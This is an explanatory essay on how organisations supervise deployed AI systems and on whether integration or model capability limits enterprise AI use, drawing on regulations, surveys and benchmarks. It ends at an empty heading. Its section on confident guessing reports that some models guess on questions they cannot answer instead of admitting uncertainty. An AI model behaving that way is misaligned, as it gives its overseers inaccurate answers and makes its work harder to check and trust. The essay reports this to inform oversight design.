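# Skills for supervising AI systems in organisations: domain expertise and AI expertise

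## What supervising a deployed AI system involves

Supervising an AI system means watching it while it does real work, judging its output, and correcting or stopping it when it goes wrong. Legal texts call this human oversight. Organisations now automate decisions such as benefit claims, medical diagnoses, recruitment and credit approvals, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions. These systems need supervision because mistakes in any of these decisions can hurt people.

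People disagree about whether AI systems should be supervised by experts in the work itself, experts in AI, or teams of both. A related dispute is over how much of the difficulty companies have with AI comes from the models and how much comes from integration, which means connecting a model to an organisation's data, software, permissions, procedures and staff. Both disputes are hard to judge without a clear picture of what supervisors do.

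The three most important parties are the provider, the deployer and the supervisor. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, defines a provider as, roughly, whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer as an organisation that uses one under its own authority. The supervisor is the person the deployer assigns to watch the system, and may also be one of its users. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the two are different people. The user is a patient talking to a mental health chatbot, and the supervisor looks out for signs of danger in the conversation.

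*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tool that reads head CT scans, estimates the probability of bleeding in the brain, highlights suspect regions and moves urgent cases up the radiologists' worklist. A software company is the provider, the hospital is the deployer, and the radiologist who reads the scans is both a user and a supervisor. Suppose the tool fails in two ways. One night it classes a scan with a plainly visible bleed as normal, but the radiologist sees the bleed. Then, over a year in which the hospital replaces its scanners and its mix of patients changes, the share of bleeds that the tool misses gradually rises from 5% to 7%, which a radiologist reading scans one at a time is unlikely to notice.

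### The supervisor's tasks

Supervision starts before the first scan, when the hospital decides where the tool may be used. The provider states an intended purpose and supplies instructions for use, and the hospital can restrict use further. Head CT tools tend to do worse when the patient moved or recently had surgery, when calcified tissue resembles blood, and when the scanner is unlike those in the training data. A hospital that knows this can decide not to use the tool on patients who recently had surgery. People have to set such limits because AI systems often don't limit their own use. The EDPS points to the fatal crash in 2016 in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and adds that even a system that registers high uncertainty may have no mechanism for handing the case to a human.

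The supervisor then has to watch the system. Gaube and colleagues argue that this works only if the relevant signs reach the supervisor in time and the supervisor notices them and reads them correctly. A radiologist who has the scan, the tool's score and the patient's earlier images on one screen is well placed to do this. If the score is in a separate program that takes six clicks to open, the radiologist probably won't look at it on a busy night.

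The tool's output is easy to misread. A score of 80% should mean that about 80 in every 100 scans with that score show a bleed, but a badly calibrated tool can give scores that are too high or too low. The coloured overlays that mark suspect regions can also mislead. A scan without a flag means only that the tool found nothing, but a tired doctor can easily take it as proof that nothing is there.

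If the radiologist concludes that the tool is wrong, the next task is to override it, for example by changing the report, calling the stroke team or asking a colleague for a second opinion. This task also includes leaving correct outputs alone, and the arithmetic further down shows how much that matters.

Stopping the system is a bigger step, and someone more senior usually takes it. In the CT example, the clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions. The COVID-19 pandemic brought the kind of change that can force a shutdown. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* tracked a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% in the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case to 21% in the three weeks after. Staff faced 43% more alerts even though the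 hospitals had 35% fewer patients. According to a review of medical AI, *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, the pandemic forced the shutdown of one widely used sepsis-alert system because it could not adapt to the change in patients.

The last task is to report faults to colleagues and the provider, because an override helps only one patient. A report can lead the provider to retrain the model, and several reports about the same scanner may be the first sign of a problem that no single report would reveal.

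The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the AI Act's list in much the same order, from understanding the system's limits to pressing a stop button.

### Checking outputs and watching the aggregate

The two failures in the hospital call for different kinds of watching. Gaube and colleagues call the first real-time oversight: a person looks at single outputs and steps in before they do harm. The second they call systemic oversight: people study results across many cases, over days or weeks or longer, and then recalibrate the model, retrain it or change how staff use it. (They add a third layer for compliance officers and regulators, who enforce rules and contracts.)

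*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats monitoring system performance as an extra duty that a supervisor may have, rather than as part of oversight. A wider definition that includes monitoring seems more useful to an organisation deciding whom to hire, since somebody has to notice when performance drifts, whether or not that work is called oversight.

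Drift in a model's performance can matter even when it is too small for individual users to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model, trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010, on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, of whom about 11 would develop sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised 7 more false alarms than it had on patients from the earlier period. On a ward, these extra errors are spread over several shifts and several doctors, so no single doctor has reason to suspect the model. Over 10,000 patients, the same drift leads to about 100 more missed cases.

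Hospitals can automate part of this monitoring. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* describes a pipeline that compares incoming patient data with earlier data over a rolling 14-day window. At one hospital, it detected shifts when the numbers of two common blood tests changed. At two others, a switch to a more sensitive version of a heart test produced no shift, although one might have expected it to cause trouble, so measuring which changes matter is more reliable than guessing.

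Aggregate figures are available only after the harm has occurred, and a good average can hide a run of serious errors in one group of patients. So the person monitoring the system for drift can't replace the radiologist, who is the only person in a position to help the current patient.

Checking every output also has practical limits. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked computer scientists and psychologists to oversee an AI that graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many still tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. A supervisor can check selected samples instead, an option that the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg describes in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues.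 She also explains the common distinction between a human "in the loop", who approves outputs, and a human "on the loop", who monitors the process and can step in. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends choosing between these roles according to the stakes, with a person in the loop for decisions above a certain value or involving vulnerable people. It also notes that staying on the loop is difficult because the supervisor needs a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones.

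Supervisors can miss some errors even when they read each output carefully. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI-drafted legal documents, separates errors of commission, such as an invented citation, from errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent that the draft leaves out. A lawyer can check a citation against a database, but can find the missing precedent only by doing the research again, because nothing in the draft points to it. The CT tool creates the same problem if radiologists look only at the scans it flags, because nobody then sees the bleeds it misses. The radiologist in the example avoids this by reading every scan, which gives up some of the time the tool could have saved.

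Supervision is harder with agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task in many steps, with little human input between steps. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many agents interact, and that such systems may need limits built in before deployment.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

A hospital can assign a supervisor to every one of these tasks and still get no benefit. Sterz and colleagues, who come from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and identify four conditions a person must meet to do so.

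*Causal power* is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A supervisor who has only a broken stop button or a complaint form that nobody reads lacks this power.

*Epistemic access* means knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which actions are available and what they would lead to. This knowledge must be sufficient for the purpose but does not have to be complete.

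*Self-control* is the ability to choose an action and carry it through. A radiologist at the end of a double shift may lack it, and so may someone whose job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander.

*Fitting intentions* means the supervisor wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other interests. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must keep an AI hiring tool fair and also invite only the strongest candidates. These duties conflict if fairness means inviting people who look weaker on paper.

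Only epistemic access depends mainly on knowledge, and even there a supervisor needs time and an adequate display to use that knowledge. Causal power depends largely on authority, along with the technical means and time to intervene. Self-control depends on working hours, workload and job design. Fitting intentions depend heavily on incentives. A hospital gives radiologists an incentive to agree with an AI tool if it rewards them for the number of scans they clear, or makes them file a report each time they contradict the tool.

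People who supervise an AI system need the authority to act on what they know. In 2020, Ofqual, the UK exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise exam grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. More expertise in the group would therefore not have changed the grades. The Royal Statistical Society also offered to help review the algorithm, but faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

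Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of the four conditions. They regard it as something that helps a person meet the conditions, and they doubt that anyone without it could be effective. They list training as a factor that can support all four conditions, and expertise in the task as one that supports epistemic access and sometimes causal power, but not self-control or intentions.

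On this account, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. A radiologist who is not allowed to switch off a faulty tool, or who never sees its error rates, is therefore not responsible for the tool's drift, even if the job description assigns that responsibility.

### Domain expertise, AI expertise and AI literacy

Supervising a deployed AI system requires both domain expertise and AI expertise. Domain expertise is knowledge of the work the AI is used for, such as radiology, contract law or vehicle engineering. It allows a radiologist to see a bleed on a scan. AI expertise is knowledge of how AI systems are built, tested and monitored, and of how they fail. Someone with this expertise knows that a new scanner can change the images a model receives enough to spoil its results, and that an overall error rate should be broken down by patient group.

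AI literacy is a lower level of AI expertise, the basic understanding that a non-specialist needs to use a system and question it. The AI Act's definition covers the skills and knowledge to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since softened companies' duty from ensuring literacy to supporting it. A radiologist with AI literacy knows that an AI tool can give wrong answers with high confidence, but that knowledge is far from enough to test whether it does.

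An oversight specialist is a supervisor who is trained to detect AI failures but is not an expert in the work the AI does. Ditz and colleagues imagine one in a hospital who monitors a system's technical functions in the aggregate while medical staff judge individual outputs.

Catching the missed bleed takes mostly domain expertise and catching the drift takes mostly AI expertise, but each also takes some of the other. When the share of patients setting off sepsis alerts more than doubled in 2020, a data analyst could see the jump on a chart, but judging whether the model was failing or the patients were sicker took medical knowledge. Gaube and colleagues expect the radiologist at the screen to know the tool's typical failures. In their CT example, they assign the systemic layer to senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers together.

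### When review reduces errors

Even a knowledgeable supervisor with full authority can make results worse. The best-known reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, both experienced and inexperienced radiologists were significantly less accurate. Sterz and colleagues note that it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere when a tool is nearly always right, and that a long run without bad consequences then makes people careless.

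Automation bias leads to over-reliance, or accepting outputs that are wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting outputs that are right. Researchers can tell the two apart by having people decide, showing them the AI's advice, and then letting them decide again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this design and notes that when a person's first answer already agrees with the AI, the result doesn't show whether the person relied on it.

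How often a supervisor overrides the system is, by itself, a poor measure of how well they supervise it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. The final decisions are 100% correct if these people override only wrong outputs, but only 33.3% correct if they override only right ones.

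A little algebra shows where the line lies. Let *p* be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, *H* the share of those wrong outputs that the supervisor corrects, and *F* the share of right outputs that the supervisor wrongly overturns. Review removes a fraction *pH* of errors, counted against all outputs, and adds a fraction (1 − *p*)*F* of new ones. The error rate after review is therefore

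*p*(1 − *H*) + (1 − *p*)*F*

and this is lower than *p* exactly when

***pH* > (1 − *p*)*F***

In a hypothetical example, two supervisors review 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, so *p* is 5%. One supervisor is vigilant and quick to intervene, while the other catches fewer errors but rarely changes a correct result.

| | No review | *H* = 60%, *F* = 10% | *H* = 40%, *F* = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
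| Wrong outputs left in place | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Right outputs overturned | 0 | 95 | 9.5 |
| Errors after review | 50 | 115 | 39.5 |

The vigilant supervisor catches 10 more of the AI's errors but still more than doubles the total number of errors, because 950 of the outputs were right to begin with and only 50 needed fixing. At this error rate, review reduces errors only if the supervisor is more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. With *H* at 60%, *F* must therefore be below about 3.2%.

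The required ratio rises as the AI improves. If 10 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, it is 99 to 1, and the more restrained supervisor, who was useful before, now increases the number of errors from 10 to about 16. *Human oversight of AI*, published in the psychology magazine In-Mind, illustrates the problem with an imaginary tool that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. A doctor who replaced the tool's answer with their own at every disagreement would reduce accuracy to 80%.

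It is hard to change *H* without also changing *F*. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the search for bad outputs as signal detection, the branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Telling supervisors to be more suspicious will usually raise both *H* and *F*, and telling them to trust the tool will lower both. Any kind of expertise helps mainly by making supervisors better at telling wrong outputs from right ones.

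The condition is based on the assumption that every justified override produces a right answer. This is always true for yes-or-no questions, because if "no bleed" is wrong, "bleed" is right, but it often fails for a treatment plan or a contract clause, where a supervisor can reject a bad draft and write another bad one. If a share *c* of justified overrides produces a right answer, the condition becomes *pHc* > (1 − *p*)*F*. In the example, the restrained supervisor stops being useful if *c* falls below about 48%.

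The formula also treats all errors as equally serious, which a hospital would not. Overturning a correct "no bleed" leads to a second look at a healthy patient, while overturning a correct "bleed" may lead to a patient's death. If nearly all of the vigilant supervisor's 95 mistakes were of the less harmful kind, the hospital might reasonably prefer that supervisor after all. To find out, it would need to measure *H* and *F* separately for missed bleeds and for false alarms, which it can do only by logging the tool's output, the radiologist's decision and the patient's actual condition.

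## Whether integration or model capability limits enterprise AI

An organisation needs supervisors only for AI systems that do real work, and many companies have few of those. In a survey the consultancy Deloitte published in January 2026, only 25% of respondents said their organisations had moved at least 40% of their AI experiments into live use, according to Business Standard's *Enterprise AI enters new phase as firms shift focus*. Another 54% expected to reach that share within three to six months.

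Some people think current models could already do much more if companies gave them the right data, permissions and procedures. Others think the models still make too many mistakes for companies to rely on them. When hiring, a company that blames integration will look for people who can connect systems and redesign work, while one that blames the models will look for people who can catch errors.

### The work of fitting a model into a company

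In *The next phase of enterprise AI* (2026), Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, wrote that the world is in a phase of "capability overhang", meaning that models can already do far more than most people and companies use them for.

In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *The Enterprise AI Readiness Gap*, more than seven in ten executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue said that constraints inside their own organisations limit AI's performance more than the technology does. Only 11% mainly blamed the technology. For every business goal in the survey, at least 62% said AI had done better than they expected.

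Suppose a manufacturer of machine parts wants an agent to answer customers who ask why their order is late, and to offer compensation where the contract requires it. The model can write a polite email on the first day, but the integration work takes much longer.

The agent first needs data. The order is in one database, the shipment is in the carrier's portal, and the reason for the delay may be in an email from the factory. Someone has to connect these sources and work out which to trust when they disagree. In the PYMNTS survey, 63% of executives named data quality as a barrier and 85% said their data was at least somewhat fragmented. TechTarget's opinion piece *The operational reality of enterprise AI* mentions an open standard, the Model Context Protocol, that spares engineers from writing custom code for each connection. But a standard connector can't determine which of two conflicting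 delivery dates is correct.

The agent also needs context, which is the information about a task and an organisation that a model receives with a request. The contract may set a penalty for late delivery, but a salesperson may have promised this customer better terms over the phone. No document records the promise, though an employee who has dealt with the customer for ten years would know to ask about it.

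Then the company has to set the agent's permissions. It could let the agent read every order and issue credits of up to €200, but never change a price. If the limits are too tight, the agent passes nearly every case to a person, but if they are too loose, it can misread a contract and repeat the mistake with hundreds of customers before anyone notices.

Old procedures can cancel out the gains from AI. If every compensation request waits two days for a finance clerk's approval, an agent that drafts the request in ten seconds saves little time. The company has to decide which requests still need the clerk and who handles the cases the agent can't. Few companies seem to have made these decisions. The newsletter Big Technology cites research by the consultancy Gartner in which 25% of procurement leaders had redesigned roles because of AI.

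Before launch, engineers need tests, which they can build from past complaints with known right answers. These should include awkward cases, such as an order that went out in two shipments or a customer who already got a refund. Engineers should run the tests again whenever the model, the data or the rules change. A pilot usually involves a small team and tidy data, so a system that did well there can still fail with more users and messier records.

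Finally, somebody has to own the system, which means deciding when it is good enough to launch, answering for its mistakes and switching it off if necessary. In the PYMNTS survey, 46% of executives named unclear ownership of processes as a barrier. Without an owner, customer service can blame a wrong refund on the IT department, which can in turn blame customer service for not writing down the rules.

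Nearly all of this work would remain even if the model were perfect. A model has no access to what was said in an unrecorded phone call, and it has no authority to issue a credit until somebody grants it. I think a company that skips this work will get poor results from any model, regardless of what surveys find.

The executives' opinions are weaker evidence. In the same survey, 99% were very or extremely confident that their data governance supports AI, which is hard to reconcile with the 85% who said their data was fragmented. The categories also overlap. If a committee refuses to let an agent issue credits because the agent makes mistakes, an executive could report a problem with internal approvals, although a more reliable model would solve it.

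### OpenAI's and Anthropic's deployment companies

In May 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic announced companies that do integration work for customers. OpenAI (2026) launched the OpenAI Deployment Company on 11 May with more than $4 billion of initial investment. OpenAI majority-owns and controls the company, in partnership with 19 investment firms, consultancies and system integrators. OpenAI also agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm, which would bring in about 150 forward deployed engineers and deployment specialists.

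A forward deployed engineer is employed by the AI supplier but works inside the customer's organisation. According to OpenAI, an engagement starts with a diagnosis of where AI could create the most value. The engineers and the customer's staff pick a few workflows. The engineers then design, build and test systems that connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data, tools, controls and processes, and put those systems into daily use. At the parts manufacturer, such an engineer might spend the first week sitting next to the people who answer complaints, and much of the next month getting access to the order database.

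Anthropic had announced a comparable company a week earlier, with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) doesn't give a sum, but Chowdhry's *Anthropic Partners With Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman, And Goldman* (2026) put the venture at $1.5 billion. The new company's intended customers are mid-sized organisations, such as community banks and regional health systems, that lack the staff to build AI systems themselves.

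Anthropic gives the example of a group of medical practices where clinicians spend hours each day on documentation, medical coding and insurance approvals. Engineers would work with the clinicians and IT staff to build tools that fit the way they already do their jobs. The engineers depend on the clinicians because the clinicians know where the time goes and what good care requires.

Both companies sell the integration services that they say customers need. A customer who believes that the models are good enough and only integration is missing has a reason to buy those services now rather than wait for a better model. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture*, noted that Anthropic's venture competes directly with the largest consulting firms for this lucrative work.

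The ventures are decent evidence that many companies struggle with integration, since investors would probably not put $4 billion into solving a problem that few customers have. But they are poor evidence that integration is the main limit, because a company that sells models gains from removing any obstacle to their use, and OpenAI and Anthropic also keep investing in better models.

### Usage data on context and cost

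Data on how companies use AI are less open to this bias, although the best-known dataset also comes from Anthropic. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) classified one million records of requests that customers' software sent to Claude, Anthropic's model, in August 2025. They wanted to know why businesses used Claude for some tasks far more than for others.

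One possible reason is that the context for some tasks is already easy for a model to access. A software company keeps its code in one place, where a model can read it. A sales strategy for an important client depends partly on a customer database and partly on what account managers and outside contacts know but haven't written down.

Appel and colleagues compared the average input and output lengths for each type of task. Input that was 1% longer went with output that was 0.38% longer, so a type of task with six times as much input as another had, on average, about twice as much output. The researchers treated long output as a rough sign of a complex task. Customers pay for the text they send, so they have a reason to send no more than the task needs. Appel and colleagues concluded that access to information might constrain complex uses more than the model's abilities do.

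The figure of 0.38 comes from comparing different types of task, so it doesn't mean that a company will get 0.38% more out of a model by adding 1% more context to the same task. It also measures length, not quality. Another possible cause, according to Appel and colleagues, is that some models perform worse as their input gets longer. That would be a limit of the models, so the figure fits both views.

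They also found that cost had little effect on use. Tasks typical of computer and mathematical jobs cost over 50% more than sales tasks but were far more common. Among otherwise similar tasks, a 1% higher cost was associated with 0.29% less use, which implies that a 10% price cut would raise use by about 3%.

Appel and colleagues concluded that capability shapes business use more than cost does. But they list ease of deployment and a task's economic value alongside capability, and their data can't separate the three. Coding, for example, does well on all of them. Their finding makes price an unlikely explanation for slow adoption in 2025, but it doesn't establish whether capability matters more than integration. Cost may matter more now. In a 2026 Gartner survey that Big Technology cites, 51% of chief information officers expected AI to raise the total cost of owning their technology.

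### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

The best-known figure in this debate comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from the NANDA initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Estrada (2025) wrote in *Fortune* that about 5% of AI pilots led to rapid revenue growth and that the vast majority had little or no measurable effect on profit and loss. Many outlets then repeated that 95% of pilots fail.

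The podcast host Wiblin (2026) read the report and found that this was a misreading. Of the organisations in the study, 60% had looked into custom AI tools, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had successfully put one into use. The 95% includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, a quarter succeeded.

The report also counted a tool as successful only if it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, and according to Wiblin it had to do so within six months. By that standard, a tool that broke even or would pay off in its second year was a failure. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) quotes the critic Werbach's point that "unsuccessful" in this sense doesn't mean zero returns. The 5% figure also leaves out general tools such as ChatGPT, which staff at over 90% of the companies regularly used for work.

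The sample was small. Estrada mentioned 150 interviews, but Wiblin found that the report is based on 52 interviews and 153 survey responses, and that the 5% appears to come from the interviews alone. That would be two or three companies. If it was three out of 52 and the companies were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 16%.

Wiblin's corrected figure has the same weakness. If 20% of 52 companies ran a pilot, that is about ten companies, and three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 11% to 60%. "A quarter of pilots succeed" is therefore not a reliable replacement for "95% of pilots fail".

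Wiblin also objects that all four authors work on AI agents or the software frameworks behind them, and recommend such frameworks as the solution. They blame failed projects on tools that don't learn, remember or adapt to their setting. But their survey found that the main obstacle was organisations' unwillingness to adopt new tools.

The report shows, at most, that few companies in a small sample had seen large, quick gains from custom AI tools by 2025. It doesn't show whether the models or the companies were at fault. Wiblin says the projects also used 2024 models, which are much weaker than today's.

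### The case that models are still the limit

Researchers can test whether integration is the only problem by giving an agent everything it needs for a piece of office work and grading the result. If integration were the only problem, the agent would do well.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeliverBench*, did this with 11 real projects, which they rebuilt with the help of 13 domain experts. The projects include financial due diligence, contract drafting and drug safety reports, and have 150 subtasks in total. An agent starts with a brief and a set of files, and receives new documents and client feedback as it works. It has to build on its own earlier work, including any mistakes it hasn't fixed.

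The best of the seven systems tested used Claude Opus 5. It scored 65.0 out of 100 on the final package and reached the pass mark of 90 points on half of the subtasks. None of the others passed more than 36% of the subtasks. All seven scored 11 to 19 points lower on the final package than on the subtasks. In one project, a closing memo and a task register gave different reasons for the work being held up. In another case, the project's own register still listed a design decision as in force after it had changed.

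Missing data can't explain these failures, because the experts checked that an agent could complete each subtask from the material provided. Models newer than Claude Opus 5 are now available and would probably score higher. Still, the result is strong evidence against the view that current agents lack only context.

Long projects are hard partly because small error rates compound. Projects in DeliverBench have about 14 subtasks on average. An agent that got each subtask right 95% of the time, and never repaired a mistake, would get all 14 right in only 49% of projects.

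AI systems do better on shorter tasks but still fail some of them. *OfficePrism* (2026) covers 420 operations that each stay within one business function. The best set-up passed 76.4% of them and the worst passed 22.6%. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra was the best model in September 2026 on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long professional documents. It met every criterion on 33.2% of the tasks, compared with 28.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

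All-or-nothing grading can make models look worse than they are. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to choose a restaurant for a dinner party from conflicting records and to name the files behind the choice. Of 531 attempts, 522 picked the right restaurant but only 152 passed. Most of the others failed only because they didn't name all the required files. The omission wouldn't matter to someone who only needed a restaurant, but it would matter to a supervisor checking the answer, who would have to search the records again.

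Confident guessing makes checking even harder. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses on questions it can't answer correctly. In September 2026, it reported rates of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* put the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. The firm had measured 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October. So current models don't have to guess this often, but a company can't assume that its next model will guess less.

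Models also struggle with unusual situations and unstated wishes. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. That is one blogger's view, though he says most feedback on the model has been negative. ShellBench includes traps of this kind. In one task, the agent should use a private calendar entry to choose a clinic appointment, but fails if it reveals the entry in its reply. In another, rows from an outdated file seem to fill the gaps in the current one.

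Nobody can write down every rule an experienced employee follows, and a model that needs them all in writing is less capable than the employee. A defender of the integration view could say that the company should have told the agent not to share private calendar entries, but that works only for this rule.

### When checking costs more than it saves

Errors cost time even when a supervisor catches them. Let *T* be the time a person needs to do a task alone, *C* the time to check an AI draft, *R* the time to repair a wrong draft, and *L* the cost, also in time, of a wrong draft that slips through. As before, *p* is the share of drafts that are wrong and *H* the share of those that the supervisor corrects. AI then saves time only if

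***C* + *pHR* + *p*(1 − *H*)*L* < *T***

To keep things simple, this assumes that people make no mistakes when they work alone and that supervisors never overturn a correct draft.

In this example, a person can do a task in 60 minutes. A supervisor catches 80% of the AI's wrong drafts and repairs each of those in 60 minutes. Each wrong draft the supervisor misses takes up 240 minutes. The table gives the average time per task, which has to be below 60 minutes for AI to help.

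| Share of drafts that are wrong | 20 minutes to check | 10 minutes to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 68 | 58 |
| 25% | 44 | 34 |
| 5% | 24.8 | 14.8 |

The best system in DeliverBench missed the pass mark on 50% of subtasks, and the best set-up in OfficePrism failed on about 24% of tasks. These rates are only a rough guide, because real drafts that miss a strict pass mark may still be useful. But with failure rates like these, an agent that writes a draft in seconds can still waste time.

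The table also shows that the error rate determines whether a better model or better integration saves more time. If half the drafts are wrong, a model that makes half as many errors cuts the total time from 68 minutes to 44, while halving the checking time cuts it only to 58. If 5% are wrong, halving the errors saves just over 2 minutes and halving the checking time saves 10. With these numbers, the two improvements save the same amount of time at an error rate of about 21%. A better model helps the company more above that rate, and integration work that speeds up checking, such as showing the source next to each figure, helps more below it.

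### Evidence that could separate the two views

Both views predict slow adoption, so it does little to show which is right. Comparing companies with access to the same models is a better test, because their results should differ widely if integration is the main limit.

The surveys suggest that results do vary a lot. Only 13% of the chief information officers in Gartner's survey thought their organisations had got significant or transformational value from AI. In a survey by the chipmaker Nvidia, reported by Business Standard, 76% of companies with more than 1,000 employees were actively using AI, compared with 64% of all respondents, and the larger companies reported stronger returns. Business Standard attributes this mainly to their greater resources and the attention their leaders can give to AI. But large companies may also have more of the routine work that suits current models. None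 of these surveys compares companies doing the same task with the same model.

ShellBench makes a cleaner comparison, although its tasks are personal errands rather than business tasks. Koc and colleagues ran 12 models in five harnesses (the software a model uses to read files and take actions) and concluded that the choice of model matters more than the choice of harness. Average pass rates ranged from 18.8% to 62.5% across models, but only from 42.9% to 45.2% across harnesses.

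That is true across all 12 models, but few large companies are choosing between the best model and the worst. The top three are only 1.1 percentage points apart on average, and for some of the leading models the harness makes a much bigger difference than that:

| Model | Lowest pass rate | Highest pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.4% (Claude Code) | 65.3% (Pi) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0% (OpenClaw and Codex) | 65.3% (Hermes) |
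| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2% (Claude Code) | 64.7% (Hermes) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.1% (Claude Code) | 63.7% (Codex) |

Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, has drawn a similar conclusion from experience. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) quotes him as saying that the harness probably causes the biggest differences in results, because the leading models are all very good. A harness is only one part of integration, though. ShellBench used each harness unmodified and gave every agent the files it needed, so it can't measure how much a company would gain from better data or procedures.

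If capability is the main limit, use should jump when a better model appears. Big Technology reports that the number of customers paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year rose from 1,500 in December 2025 to 11,900 in June 2026. Most companies don't reorganise their data and procedures that fast, so the rise is some evidence for the capability view. But the rise could have come mostly from software companies, whose code was already well organised.

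Other figures suggest that integration, rather than model capability, is the limit. In Deloitte's survey, the share of employees with approved access to AI tools rose in a year from under 40% to around 60%. Of those with access, fewer than 60% used the tools in their daily work, about the same as the year before, although models had improved a great deal. This evidence is weaker than it seems, since many of the employees who gained access that year may have jobs that suit AI less well.

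The payments company Ramp found that 55.9% of businesses paid for AI in September 2026, but that spending on tokens, the units of text by which suppliers charge, didn't grow in August or September, even though GPT-6 Astra was out by early September. But two months is too short for most companies to build anything around a new model. Use can also rise while spending stays flat if tasks become cheaper, and Artificial Analysis estimated that GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1's overall score at about 40% of the cost per task.

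In the Economic Index, the share of Claude conversations that involved searching electronic sources rose from 0.03% to 0.49% between early 2025 and August 2025. Appel and colleagues think the likely cause was a web search feature that Anthropic released in March. The feature gave Claude a new connection to information, which is closer to integration than to a smarter model. But customers didn't have to build this connection themselves, because Anthropic built it once for everyone.

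So far, a new model often creates more integration work, though suppliers and better models may gradually take that work over. In October 2026 the news site VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Marshall reports that 47% said their company had replaced the model in a live system in the past year. Of those, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% said it took almost no effort. In 45% of cases, performance dropped and the company had to rework the application, or it went back to the old model.

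Engineers tailor prompts, tools and tests to one model, but the next model behaves differently. PayPal now does less fine-tuning (training a model further on a company's own examples), partly because it would have to repeat the work for each new model.

The survey didn't ask why companies changed models, so some may have moved to a cheaper and weaker one. It also covers only existing systems. A better model might still make a new system much quicker to build, for example because it copes with messy data that an older model needed someone to clean. I know of no figures that settle this-

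Miller (2026) argues in *As AI gets faster, the enterprise bottleneck moves* that as models improve, the bottleneck shifts to data, identity, workflows and testing. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose an agent's model can handle 90% of cases when it has the right information, and the company supplies that information in 40% of cases. The agent then succeeds in 36% of cases. A perfect model would raise this to 40%, while supplying the information in 50% of cases would raise it to 45%. If the model could handle only 30% of cases, the agent would succeed in 12%. Improving the model to handle 40% would then raise success to 16%, while supplying the information in 50% of cases would raise it to 15%.

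The evidence suggests that the limit depends on the work. For short, well-defined tasks where errors are already rare, integration probably holds companies back more than model capability does. For long projects in which the facts keep changing, agents fail too often even when given all the material.

### The skills each view calls for

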